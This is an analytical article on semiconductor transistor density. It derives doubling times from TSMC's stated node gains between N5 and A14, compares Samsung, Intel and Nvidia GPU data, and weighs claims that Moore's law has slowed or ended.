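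Logic density and chip density are easy to confuse when their values are close. TSMC first said A14 would have more than 20 percent higher logic density than N2, and later said it would have about 20 percent higher chip density. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025), Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, put A14's density at 1.23 times N2's for logic and at least 1.2 times for a mixed chip.

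Those two numbers imply that other parts of the chip also shrink on A14. If SRAM and analog circuits stayed the same size, a 1.23 times gain in logic density would make the chip only 10 percent denser. To reach 20 percent, the half of the chip that holds SRAM and analog circuits must become about 17 percent denser on average. Shrinking the memory cell from 0.021 to 0.017 square micrometres would provide most of that gain, if the supporting circuits shrink with it. The analog circuits would then need to become only about 9 percent denser.

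### Transistors per square millimetre in finished chips

The most direct measure divides a finished chip's transistor count by its area. Apple's A14 phone processor, which is unrelated to TSMC's A14 node, was the first chip made on N5. It has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres, or 134 MTr/mm², which is 22 percent below the 171 that analysts expected of N5. Angstronomics treated the gap as the first sign that the analysts' figure was wrong. Later N5 chips did not reach 171 either.

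The Apple chip's density is within 3 percent of the 137.6 MTr/mm² that Bohr's measure gives for N5. The close match is partly luck, because the chip also contains SRAM and analog circuits, which the formula leaves out. At six transistors per bit, an SRAM array with 33.3 Mb per square millimetre has 200 MTr/mm², well above the densest N5 logic. A large cache therefore raises a chip's average density and can hide loose packing elsewhere. WikiChip's *MTr/mm²* warns of this effect, and Bohr rejected whole-chip counts as a measure of a process for the same reason.

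Logic in a real chip falls short of the theoretical density for several reasons. The wiring between cells limits how closely they can be packed, and on recent nodes the lowest wiring layers are often the tightest constraint. Designers leave gaps around hot spots and at the borders between logic and SRAM. Input/output circuits contain few transistors for the area they occupy.

Fast cells reduce density most in processors built for speed. The high-performance cells on N5 reach 92.3 MTr/mm², a third less than the dense ones. Angstronomics noted that this happens to be close to the average for Nvidia's H100, an AI data-centre chip made on a process in the same family. The H100 and the Apple processor differ in density by about 30 percent, and little of that difference comes from the manufacturing technology.

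The transistor count depends on whether it is taken from the circuit diagram or the physical layout. For example, to drive a long wire, a designer can replace a simple inverter with one that has two gates side by side, which together act as a single larger transistor. This pair counts as one transistor in the diagram but two in the layout. Companies seldom state which method they use, so small differences between manufacturers' figures mean little.

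### One hypothetical node on six measures

Suppose a foundry replaces a node with a new one after two years. The CPP falls from 50 to 48 nanometres and the cell height from 150 to 125 nanometres. A redesigned flip-flop is 19 CPPs wide instead of 20, while the NAND gate stays at three. The SRAM cell shrinks from 0.021 to 0.020 square micrometres, and cells fill 72 percent of an SRAM array instead of 70 percent. Analog circuits do not shrink.

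Mixed chip density can be calculated from a 100-square-millimetre chip on the old node with TSMC's mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. On the new node, the logic shrinks to 39.1 square millimetres and the SRAM to 27.8, while the analog circuits stay at 20, for a total of 86.9.

The finished product also starts at 100 square millimetres. On the old node, its logic reaches 60 percent of Bohr's figure and its analog circuits have 10 MTr/mm², so the whole chip has about 12 billion transistors. On the new node, its designers use more of the fast cells to raise the clock speed, so the logic reaches only 55 percent of Bohr's figure. The chip then takes up 90.4 square millimetres. The last column of the table shows the doubling time if a new node brought the same gain every two years.

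| Measure | Old node | New node | Density gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPP × cell height | 7,500 nm² | 6,000 nm² | 25% | 6.2 years |
| Bohr's logic density | 192 MTr/mm² | 246 MTr/mm² | 28% | 5.6 years |
| SRAM cell | 0.021 µm² | 0.020 µm² | 5% | 28 years |
| SRAM array | 33.3 Mb/mm² | 36.0 Mb/mm² | 8% | 18 years |
| Mixed chip density | 100 mm² | 86.9 mm² | 15% | 9.8 years |
| Finished chip | 120 MTr/mm² | 132 MTr/mm² | 11% | 14 years |

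If the designers had kept the old proportion of fast cells, the finished chip would have gained the full 15 percent. They gave up about 4 square millimetres for speed, and that choice alone lengthened the doubling time by four years.

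## Density gains from N5 to A14 and the doubling time they imply

TSMC began volume production of N5 in 2020 and plans to begin volume production of A14 in 2028. By TSMC's own figures, chip density grows by a factor of about 1.8 over those eight years, which implies a doubling time of about 9.5 years. Logic density grows by a factor of about 2.4, which implies a doubling time of 6.5 years. The report's eight-year doubling time lies between these two results, both of which change by years if the calculation starts from a different node.

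### TSMC's nodes, their dates and their gains

TSMC suits the calculation because it publishes a density gain for nearly every new node. Each row of the table compares a node with the older node TSMC chose as its baseline, which is not always the one just before it. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Node | Volume production | Baseline | Logic density | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | N16 | 3x | – |
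| N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.84x | about 1.5x (calculated) |
| N3E | 2023 | N5 | 1.6x | about 1.3x |
| N2 | late 2025 | N3E | up to 1.2x | 1.15x |
| N2P | second half of 2026 (planned) | N3E | 1.2x | 1.15x |
| A16 | 2027 (planned) | N2P | – | 1.07x to 1.10x |
| N2U | 2028 (planned) | N2P | 1.02x to 1.03x | – |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | N2 | 1.23x | about 1.2x |
| A13 | 2029 (planned) | A14 | 1.06x | 1.06x |
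| A12 | 2029 (planned) | A16 | – | – |

TSMC's web page *Optimized for Mobile and AI* gives the gains for N7, N2P and A16, and the abstract of a 2019 TSMC conference paper gives the logic gain for N5. For N2, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* gives 15 percent for mixed designs and up to 20 percent for logic alone. N2P is faster than N2 and uses less power, but both have the same density gains over N3E, so N2P fits no more transistors into the same area.

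In *Business Activities*, a chapter of its annual report, TSMC counted 2025 as the fourth year of volume production for N3 and the third for N3E, so they started in 2022 and 2023. The table omits the original N3 because TSMC uses N3E as the baseline for N2. For N5, Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, put the start of volume production in the first half of 2020, and the news site DV Hardware expected it in April or May.

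Sources differ on when A16 enters mass production. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026. But in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), TSMC's Kevin Zhang said the process would be ready in 2026 but volume production would probably begin in 2027, because the timing depends on customers. The later date fits the other rows better. The Tom's Hardware article also lists N2U under 2027 in a table and under 2028 in the text, and 2028 is the year TSMC announced.

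Volume production starts long before most of a foundry's chips use the new node. In the third quarter of 2026, almost a year after N2 entered volume production, it accounted for 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 33 percent for N3 and 28 percent for N5 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The table therefore tracks the densest process TSMC can run in volume, and the average chip TSMC sells is several years behind that process.

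TSMC stated N5's density gains separately for each type of circuit, so the gain for a whole chip has to be calculated. SemiWiki reported from the 2019 conference that the gains were about 1.84 times for logic, 1.35 for SRAM and 1.3 for analog circuits. A 100-square-millimetre chip with TSMC's later standard mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog would shrink to 27.2 + 22.2 + 15.4 = 64.8 square millimetres, a density gain of 1.54 times.

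The result agrees fairly well with estimates made at the time. Cadence, which makes chip design software, expected chips to become 35 to 40 percent smaller, and DV Hardware tied that estimate to the 60/30/10 mix of a typical phone processor. With that mix, the same calculation gives a chip 37.5 percent smaller.

### Where the eight-year figure comes from

Three gains link N5 to A14. For chip density, they multiply to

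1.3 × 1.15 × 1.2 = 1.79

and a gain of 1.79 times in eight years gives a doubling time of

8 × ln 2 / ln 1.79 = 9.5 years

This is growth of 7.6 percent a year. For logic density, the three gains are larger:

1.6 × 1.2 × 1.23 = 2.36

Logic density therefore grows 11.3 percent a year and doubles in 6.5 years. If A14's logic gain is 20 percent, the minimum TSMC promised, instead of the 23 percent Zhang gave, the doubling time rises to 6.6 years.

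A doubling time of eight years would require density to exactly double between 2020 and 2028. TSMC's standard mix falls short of that and pure logic exceeds it, but a chip with more logic than the standard mix comes close. TSMC's figures imply that the non-logic parts of the chip did not get denser at N3E, gained about 10 percent at N2 and will gain about 17 percent at A14. For a chip that is 70 percent logic, weighting the gains by each part's share of the chip gives increases of 1.42, 1.17 and 1.21 times at the three steps. Together they multiply density by 2.01, which implies a doubling time of 7.9 years.

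That average is slightly optimistic. The stricter method of shrinking the old chip part by part gives a doubling time of 8.5 years for the same 70 percent logic share, and it raises the doubling time for TSMC's standard mix from 9.5 to 10.5 years. "About eight years" is therefore a reasonable round number for a chip that is mostly logic, but it is too short for TSMC's standard mix.

The dates are also uncertain. The interval is eight years if N5 started in spring 2020 and A14 starts in spring 2028. TSMC has given only the year for A14, though Tom's Hardware guessed that it would start in the first half, in time for consumer devices launched that autumn. If A14 starts at the end of 2028, the interval would be about 8.7 years, and the doubling times would rise to 10.3 years for chip density and 7.0 years for logic density.

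Rounding affects the doubling time less. In the transcript of TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei described A14's gain in chip density as "close to 20%". If he meant 18 percent, chip density would double in 9.8 years instead of 9.5.

Density growth also slowed within the period, which a single doubling time doesn't show. The next table gives the doubling time for each step, with intervals in whole calendar years.

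| Step | Years | Chip-density gain | Doubling time | Logic gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2 | 1.54x | 3.2 years | 1.84x | 2.3 years |
| N5 to N3E | 3 | 1.3x | 7.9 years | 1.6x | 4.4 years |
| N3E to N2 | 2 | 1.15x | 9.9 years | 1.2x | 7.6 years |
| N2 to A14 | 3 | 1.2x | 11.4 years | 1.23x | 10.0 years |

On both measures, each step is slower than the one before. The slowdown after the step from N7 to N5 is too large for the choice of months to explain. The apparent slowdown at A14 is less certain. N2 started in the last quarter of 2025, so if A14 arrives in the spring of 2028, the gap is about 2.4 years instead of three. Logic density would then double in 8.0 years and chip density in 9.1, about the same pace as from N3E to N2.

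### How the starting node changes the result

The step from N7 to N5 took two years and raised chip density by more than half. The calculation in the previous part starts just after that step. Including the step, or starting even later, gives very different doubling times.

| From | To | Years | Chip-density gain | Doubling time | Logic gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 (2018) | A14 (2028) | 10 | 2.8x | 6.8 years | 4.3x | 4.7 years |
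| N5 (2020) | N2 (late 2025) | 5.5 | 1.5x | 9.5 years | 1.9x | 5.8 years |
| N5 (2020) | A14 (2028) | 8 | 1.8x | 9.5 years | 2.4x | 6.5 years |
| N5 (2020) | A13 (2029) | 9 | 1.9x | 9.7 years | 2.5x | 6.8 years |
| N3E (2023) | A14 (2028) | 5 | 1.4x | 10.8 years | 1.5x | 8.9 years |

Moving the start back two years, from N5 to N7, takes almost three years off the doubling time for chip density. Starting with N16, which entered volume production in 2015, has a larger effect. N7 had three times the logic density of N16, so from N16 to A14 logic density grows 13-fold in 13 years and doubles every 3.5 years. Someone could use TSMC's figures correctly to argue either that Moore's law is in fairly good health, by citing the 3.5 years, or that it is over, by citing the doubling time of 10.8 years from N3E to A14.

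The end date matters much less. Chip density doubles in 9.5 years whether the calculation stops at N2, which TSMC already makes, or at A14, which it only plans to make. The estimate of slow growth since 2020 therefore does not depend on a forecast.

Starting in 2020 makes sense because growth changed at about that time, and a planner in 2026 wants to know the current pace. Fred Chen's SemiWiki forum post *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* plots the gains from N16 onwards against the traditional doubling per node. The move from N7 to N5 already fell short of a doubling, and the gains kept shrinking after that. One reader remarked that TSMC would need all the nodes from N5 to A16 to match the gain from N7 to N5. The chip-density figures support this. Density rises by a factor of 1.60 to 1.64 from N5 to A16, slightly more than the 1.54 from N7 to N5, but over seven years instead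 of two.

One objection to starting in 2020 is that it makes growth look slower by leaving out the last big gain, from N7 to N5. The size of that gain is disputed. TSMC reported 84 percent, while Angstronomics measured 52 percent. Logic density from N7 to A14 doubles in 4.7 years using TSMC's figure and 5.4 years using Angstronomics'. If TSMC overstated the gain, density grew more slowly before 2020 than its figures imply, and the subsequent slowdown was smaller.

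The doubling times closest to eight years in the table are 8.9 years, for logic density from N3E to A14, and 6.8 years, for chip density from N7 to A14. Most of the combinations that start in 2020 or later give between 6.5 and 11 years, so an accurate short answer would give that range and state which density measure it uses.

### A16 and A14 are separate branches

TSMC's newer nodes no longer all build on the one before. A16 and A14 both start from the 2-nanometre family. A16 is N2P with its power wiring moved to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signals. A14 has smaller transistors and new standard cells but keeps the power wiring on the front, so it does not include A16's improvement.

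Someone reading the table from top to bottom could easily multiply the two gains anyway. The chain would then be

1.3 × 1.15 × 1.10 × 1.2 = 1.97

which over eight years gives a doubling time of 8.2 years. Adding N2U's 3 percent as well would bring it down to 7.8. So a calculation with one or two extra factors that do not belong in it lands almost exactly on eight years, from the chip-density figures that really give 9.5. Anyone who meets the eight-year figure with a list of TSMC's chip-density gains behind it should check for this error first.

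A14 has about 1.2 times the chip density of the 2-nanometre family, and A16 has 1.07 to 1.10 times, so A14 is about 9 to 12 percent denser than A16 (1.2 divided by 1.10 and by 1.07). Chips on A16 should reach the market about a year earlier than chips on A14. From N5 in 2020 to A16 in 2027, chip density grows at a rate that would double it in 9.8 to 10.3 years, a little slower than on the path to A14.

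The branches meet again in 2029 with A12, which adds power wiring on the back to the A14 platform. TSMC has not quantified A12's gains. Zhang told Tom's Hardware that the wiring on the back must shrink along with the front for the whole chip to become denser, and the site expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. If that holds for density, the product of 1.97 would apply to A12, one year later than the mistaken calculation assumes, and the doubling time would be 9.2 years.

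Tom's Hardware says TSMC deliberately split its nodes by market. TSMC plans a new node every year for phones and other consumer devices, where customers accept small improvements and care about cost. It plans a larger step every two years for AI and other data-centre chips, with A16 followed by A12, so about half of its new nodes are not meant for AI chips.

A13 belongs in the chain after A14 but does little to change the recent trend. It is an optical shrink, meaning that TSMC prints the same design at about 97 percent of its former width and height, which raises density by 6.3 percent. That gain comes a year after A14. At this pace density would double in 11.4 years, the same as with a 20 percent gain every three years.

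N2U adds much less, only 2 to 3 percent in logic. If memory and analog circuits stay the same size, a chip with TSMC's standard mix becomes only 1 to 1.5 percent denser. Extrapolating the logic gain from N2 in 2025 to N2U in 2028 would give a doubling time of at least 70 years, but this doesn't reflect the industry's progress, because TSMC will sell the much denser A14 in the same year. A trend calculation should use only the densest node available at each date.

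### Why TSMC sells steps of 2 or 3 percent

A chip company that moves to A14 needs new design software and new versions of the reusable circuit blocks it has licensed or built. N2U, by contrast, is compatible with blocks designed for N2P. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a company that launches an expensive product on N2P in 2027 and reuses its circuits for a mid-range product on N2U in 2028. The company pays for most of the design once and gets a slightly better process for the second product.

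Customers also pay for improvements other than density. N2U cuts power by 8 to 10 percent at the same speed, which a phone maker may value more than a chip that is 1 percent smaller.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is another reason. N2U will use a process that TSMC will by then have run for more than two years, while a new node usually starts with more defects. The clearest precedent is N6, a variant of N7 that TSMC has made in volume since 2020. TSMC used extreme ultraviolet light for more layers and so needed fewer masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer. Customers who reused an N7 design got chips of the same size, but more of them worked, and those who redid the layout with denser standard cells also got a smaller chip.

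N6 also offered a much larger density gain than N2U will. HEXUS reported that Wei promised 18 percent more logic density than N7, with fully compatible designs. A customer in 2020 could therefore get almost as large a gain in logic density from a variant of N7 as TSMC now promises from the full step to A14. This is partly because N6 gave customers smaller standard cells, and N2U has less room for that sort of improvement.

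Some variants save area without shrinking anything. N3X, a fast version of the 3-nanometre process, is 5 percent faster than N3P with the same cells. According to TSMC, a customer that had been using larger cells to reach its target speed can switch to smaller ones on N3X and cut the area by 9 percent. This raises density by almost 10 percent, but only for customers that had been using the larger cells, so the gain does not appear in any table of node gains.

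TSMC also has its own reasons for offering variants. Wei said in July 2026 that developing a technology such as A14, building the factories and reaching high output now takes five to seven years. Variants give TSMC something new to sell in between and keep older equipment in use. They also make progress look faster than it is. TSMC's plans for 2025 to 2029 include N2, N2P, A16, N2U, A14, A13 and A12, but a buyer who always wants the highest chip density would move only from N2 to A16 to A14 and then to A13 or A12.

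### What TSMC has disclosed about A14

A14 provides the last of the three gains in the calculation, so its progress matters for the estimate. TSMC is due to describe it in a paper at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) in San Francisco on December 14, 2026, according to 권 (2026) in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*.

凤凰网 reported that the material TSMC submitted repeats the gain of about 20 percent in chip density over N2. *Proliferating AI Advancements* (Keller, 2025), a message from the head of TSMC's North American business, gave the same figure, so the target has held for more than a year of development. The figure is TSMC's own, for its own mix of circuits, and nobody outside the company can check it until finished chips are on sale.

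A14's smaller SRAM cell helps keep the chip gain close to the logic gain. According to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026), the cell has barely changed since N5 but would shrink by almost 20 percent at A14. The gap between the chip and logic doubling times should therefore stop widening, at least for one node.

The paper also covers chip stacking, which A14 supports with copper connections spaced 4.5 micrometres apart, or about 49,000 per square millimetre if they form a square grid. TSMC plans to offer one A14 chip stacked on another in 2029. Stacking puts more transistors above each square millimetre of the circuit board, but it doesn't count towards the chain of density gains because the density of each chip stays the same and the customer still pays for two pieces of silicon.

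The schedule looks fairly solid. In *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, Shilov (2026) reported in November that TSMC had released version 0.9 of the design kit, the rules and models customers need to lay out a chip. Risk production, in which a foundry makes wafers before it has finished qualifying the process, should begin in 2027. In July, Wei said that test devices had reached close to 90 percent of their target performance and that close to 90 percent of the 256-megabit SRAM test chips worked. But a one-year delay would raise the doubling time for chip density from 9.5 to 10.7 years.

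### Intel and Samsung

Samsung's 3-nanometre process implies a doubling time close to TSMC's. Its first version was 19 percent denser than Samsung's 5-nanometre process. Samsung began producing the 5-nanometre node in 2020 and the 3-nanometre node in 2022, so density at that pace would double in 8.0 years. The agreement with the eight-year figure is mostly chance, since it rests on a single step. Samsung promised that the second version would be 54 percent denser than the 5-nanometre process, which would imply a much shorter doubling time unless that version arrived five years after the 5-nanometre node.

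The gain of 19 percent is also less impressive because the baseline was weak. DV Hardware wrote in 2020 that Samsung's 5-nanometre process would barely improve on the density of its predecessor.

Samsung's later plans, like TSMC's, include several versions of one node before the next. It started its first 2-nanometre process in 2025 and the second version in 2026, according to 권. A third version, with design and manufacturing changes that make chips smaller, should follow in 2027 or 2028, and a 1.4-nanometre node should follow in 2029. If both companies keep to their schedules, Samsung's 1.4-nanometre chips would arrive a year after TSMC's A14.

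Intel's record is harder to turn into a doubling time because the result depends on whether we count from a node's first version or a later variant. Density roughly doubled from Intel 7 to Intel 4, and the first processors on the two nodes went on sale in 2021 and 2023. Counting from 2021, the doubling took about two years, which matches the old pace of Moore's law. But Intel 7 is a variant of the 10-nanometre process that Intel had been using for laptop chips since 2019, and counting from then, the same doubling took about four years.

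Intel now refines its nodes much as TSMC does. Its 18A-P process keeps 18A's design rules and, according to the summary for the VLSI Symposium, improves speed and energy use, much like N2P does for N2. Starting in 2027 or 2028, Intel's next full node, 14A, will use a new generation of lithography machines that can print finer patterns. TSMC plans to do without those machines through 2029, so the two companies will try to raise density by different means at about the same time.

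## What measurements of actual chips show, 1971 to 2026

Finished chips also show the slowdown seen in the foundries' figures. The Intel 4004 of 1971 had 2,300 transistors on about 12 square millimetres, or 190 per square millimetre. Apple's A14 phone processor of 2020 had 134 million per square millimetre. Density therefore grew about 700,000-fold in 49 years, doubling every 2.5 years on average. Five years later, the densest chips on sale were about 35 percent denser than the A14, which implies a doubling time of 11.5 years. The number of transistors per chip kept growing much faster than density.

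### The densest chips on sale

In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021), the writer Veedrac used data from Wikipedia to track transistor density on the leading node, and found that it had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century with very little deviation. Veedrac preferred density to transistor counts because chip size is largely a business decision. Apple's A14 covered 88 square millimetres, while Nvidia's A100, a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work), covered 826.

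The article also put the total gain in density at more than 30 million times, but doubling every 2.5 years for 50 years gives only about a millionfold gain. Thirty million is closer to the growth in transistors per chip, so the figure probably comes from transistor counts.

In 2021 Veedrac saw no sign of a slowdown. The densest chip on the graph was Apple's M1, a laptop processor from 2020 made on N5. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac found "a stark lack of progress". TSMC's 3-nanometre processes had raised the density of the best chips by only about 35 percent, largely because SRAM had stopped shrinking. TSMC states a gain in chip density of about 30 percent for N3E over N5, so in this case the foundry's figure is close to what real products show.

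If the whole gain came with the first 3-nanometre chips in 2023, density was doubling every seven years until then. Chips got little denser over the next two years, which is why the doubling time measured over all five years is 11.5 years.

On the old trend, density would have quadrupled in those five years. Veedrac argued that the shortfall was not unusual, because the M1 had been above the trend line and chips had often fallen about as far below it just before a major new node. That argument holds only if the next nodes bring large gains. With the gains TSMC states for N2 and A14, the densest chips of 2028 would be about 1.9 times as dense as the M1, compared with about nine times on the old trend.

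### Six waves in Intel's record

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel. They fitted constant growth rates and found that density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. In the later period, transistors per chip doubled faster than density, every 25 months, because chip area was also doubling every 8.3 years.

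These three figures are consistent. Density doubled 0.36 times a year and chip area 0.12 times, so the transistor count doubled 0.48 times a year, or once every 25 months. The 8.3 years is the doubling time for chip area, and its closeness to the eight-year doubling time for density is a coincidence.

A constant growth rate fitted the data poorly, and every chip since 1999 was denser than the fitted line predicted. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit with six S-shaped waves. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three.

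| Middle of the wave | Density when it levelled off (transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 18 |
| 1972 | 350 |
| 1980 | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | about 700,000 |
| 2008 | 10 million |

A tenfold rise in nine years is a doubling every 2.7 years, which agrees with the 33-month average. That rate averages two phases, a rise in which density doubled every 1.8 years and a later period in which it hardly grew.

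The evidence for exactly six waves is fairly weak. Burg and Ausubel searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches of several years, which favoured finding waves. The six curves also need 18 parameters to describe at most 55 yearly values. Burg and Ausubel allowed for this by using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Constant growth scored −26, two long waves −40 and six waves −46, so most of the improvement came from replacing constant growth with two waves.

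Some of the steps may also reflect one company's product schedule. The density of Intel's densest chip doesn't rise until Intel introduces a new node, even if a competitor has already introduced one. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* objected that the analysis rests on Intel, whose progress had stalled while TSMC and Samsung continued to advance. Intel also stopped publishing transistor counts and die sizes in 2014, shortly before its schedule slipped badly.

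### Why transistor counts keep doubling

Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, collected data on 2,102 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and 1,929 GPUs released by Intel, AMD and Nvidia since 2000. They found that the number of transistors per chip was still growing exponentially. Among GPUs made by TSMC, denser processes explained much of the growth, but the largest dies had also grown. Sun and colleagues concluded that smaller transistors alone could not keep up with Moore's law. Their data end in 2019, before the slow period in TSMC's figures begins.

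Two analyses from 2026 include recent chips and seem to contradict each other. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents early results from a processor database that Koomey built with colleagues at MIT. Its chart shows the geometric mean of transistors per CPU for each year from 1975 to 2025, beside a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

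An automated analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), found no clear slowdown in Wikipedia's list of microprocessors. Transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026. The doubling time rose from 2.08 years before 2009 to 2.44 years after it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For 2017 to 2026 alone, the doubling time was 1.87 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.51 to 2.44.

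The choice of chips probably explains much of the disagreement. Koomey's chart covers only CPUs and uses a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large ones. For two chips with 10 billion and 160 billion transistors, the geometric mean is 40 billion and the ordinary average is 85 billion. Wikipedia's recent entries mix phone processors, GPUs, AI accelerators and server processors made of several dies. As the list became more varied, the share of the variation in transistor counts explained by release year fell from 88 to 35 percent.

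Neither analysis measures density, since larger dies also raise the transistor count. The extreme case is a chip from the start-up Cerebras that takes up most of a wafer. It has 1.2 trillion transistors on 46,225 square millimetres, or 26 million per square millimetre, about a fifth of the density of Apple's A14.

Putting several dies in one package also raises the transistor count without a new node. The M1 had 16 billion transistors. Within a year and a half, Apple was selling the M1 Ultra, which joins two larger dies from the same family and has 114 billion, about seven times as many.

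Whether such a package counts as one chip or two depends on the definition. Sun and colleagues counted it as one chip if programmers could use it as one. They counted only one of the two GPU chips on Nvidia's K80 board, which were connected by a relatively slow link. Under the same rule, Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPU is a single chip because a much faster link connects its two dies.

Nvidia has used "GPU" to mean both a package and a single die within it. According to notes by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, Nvidia said in 2025 that it would count dies instead of packages in the names of its server racks, starting with the Rubin generation. A rack with 72 two-die packages would thus be listed as having 144 GPUs instead of 72, with the same number of transistors.

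### Area and density in Nvidia's GPUs

Lithography machines can print a die of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's dies approached this limit before the company moved to two dies per GPU with Blackwell. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, also has two dies, each around 800 square millimetres according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*.

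Nvidia gives Rubin's transistor count as 336 billion, about 62 percent more than the latest Blackwell version, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. In the table, Blackwell's dies are also assumed to be about 800 square millimetres. The table includes the older H100, which has a single die.

| GPU | Year | Transistors | Total die area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
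| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 MTr/mm² |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 208 billion | about 1,600 mm² | about 130 MTr/mm² |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | about 1,600 mm² | about 210 MTr/mm² |

From the H100 to Blackwell, the transistor count grew 2.6 times, the product of a 1.97-fold increase in area and a 1.32-fold increase in density. That is 1.38 doublings, about 0.97 from area and 0.40 from density. Nvidia therefore got about 70 percent of the growth by using more silicon.

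From Blackwell to Rubin, die area stayed about the same, so nearly all of the 62 percent increase in transistor count came from higher density. This breakdown is approximate because the die areas are rounded. If Blackwell's dies were 750 square millimetres and Rubin's were at the limit of 858, area would have grown 14 percent and density about 41 percent.

Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, transistors per GPU doubled every 1.9 years, slightly faster than Moore's 1975 forecast. Density doubled every 3.6 years, much more slowly than the count but still more than twice as fast as the eight-year trend.

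Much of this faster growth came from packing transistors more tightly. The H100's density is 71 percent of the 137.6 MTr/mm² that Bohr's measure gives for the densest N5 cells. Rubin uses N3P, a variant of N3E, and reaches 97 percent of WikiChip Fuse's 215.6 MTr/mm² for N3E. The change of node multiplied density by 1.57, and tighter packing multiplied it by another 1.36. Without the packing gain, density would have doubled every 6.2 years. Some of that gain may come from larger memory caches.

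Nvidia would struggle to repeat either the packing gain or the jump in area. Rubin's density is already close to that of the node's smallest logic cells, and doubling the area again would take four dies in one package. Nvidia had planned a four-die version, but unofficial reports cited by HWCooling say the company cancelled it because of technical problems.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected Rubin's silicon to cover about 2.4 times the area of the H100's, or about 1,950 square millimetres, but two dies can cover at most 1,716. The forecast was closer on the change of node, which Dean expected to bring a gain of 1.7 times.

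### Intel's slipping schedule

Intel's schedule slipped before TSMC's density gains shrank. In July 2015, Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that the last two nodes had each taken closer to two and a half years than two. Intel also postponed its first 10-nanometre chips to the second half of 2017, but didn't sell them in large numbers until 2019, about five years after its first 14-nanometre chips. The planned 2.7-fold density gain over those five years was equivalent to doubling every 3.5 years, rather than every 2.4 years if Intel had met its 2017 target.

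Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, at first insisted that Moore's law was "alive and well". In a later talk at MIT, he estimated that the industry was "doubling effectively closer to every three years" (EMSNow, *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*).

Intel's transistor density grew more slowly than that. It increased by a factor of about 5.4 in the nine years after the company's first 14-nanometre chips, or a doubling every 3.7 years. This includes the rough doubling with Intel 4 in 2023.

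When the largest package had about 100 billion transistors, Gelsinger still expected Intel to make a product with a trillion by 2030. He was counting on stacking chips as well as on new transistors and nodes, so Intel could meet the target even if the density of each die grew slowly. Reaching a trillion in 2030 from Rubin's 336 billion in 2026 would require the number of transistors to double every 2.5 years.

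### Dead, slowed or alive

People who call Moore's law dead, slowed or alive are often talking about different quantities or different years.

| Position | Quantity | Years covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive: The Stochastic Parrot | Transistors per chip | 1970–2026 | 2.1 years |
| Slowed: Gelsinger, in EMSNow | Progress of new nodes | Early 2020s | About 3 years |
| Slowed: some AI hardware forecasters | Density | Recent historical trend | 3.1 years |
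| Paused: *The pace of progress, 4 years later* | Density of the best chips | 2020–2025 | 11.5 years (calculated) |
| Dead: Jensen Huang of Nvidia | Performance at a constant price | 2026 | None given |

Our World in Data also considers that Moore's law still holds. It wrote in 2023 that the number of transistors per chip had doubled every two years for more than half a century. This claim, too, is about transistors per chip, not density.

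Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told his company's conference in March 2026 that "Moore's Law has run out of steam", according to Nvidia's transcript (2026). He described the law as a doubling of performance every couple of years at about the same price. Rising silicon costs could end that trend even if density kept growing. Huang has a commercial reason to make this argument, because he went on to present Nvidia's specialised computing as the replacement.

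Two months earlier, a journalist had asked Huang whether gaming GPUs would ever again make a large jump in conventional graphics power. In Club386's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told me how AI will dominate PC gaming*, he answered that Moore's law "has ended" and that Nvidia already makes its chips as large as it can. The journalist did not entirely accept the claim about Moore's law, because transistors are still shrinking, though more slowly. The claim about chip size is easier to defend, since a single die cannot grow past the lithography limit.

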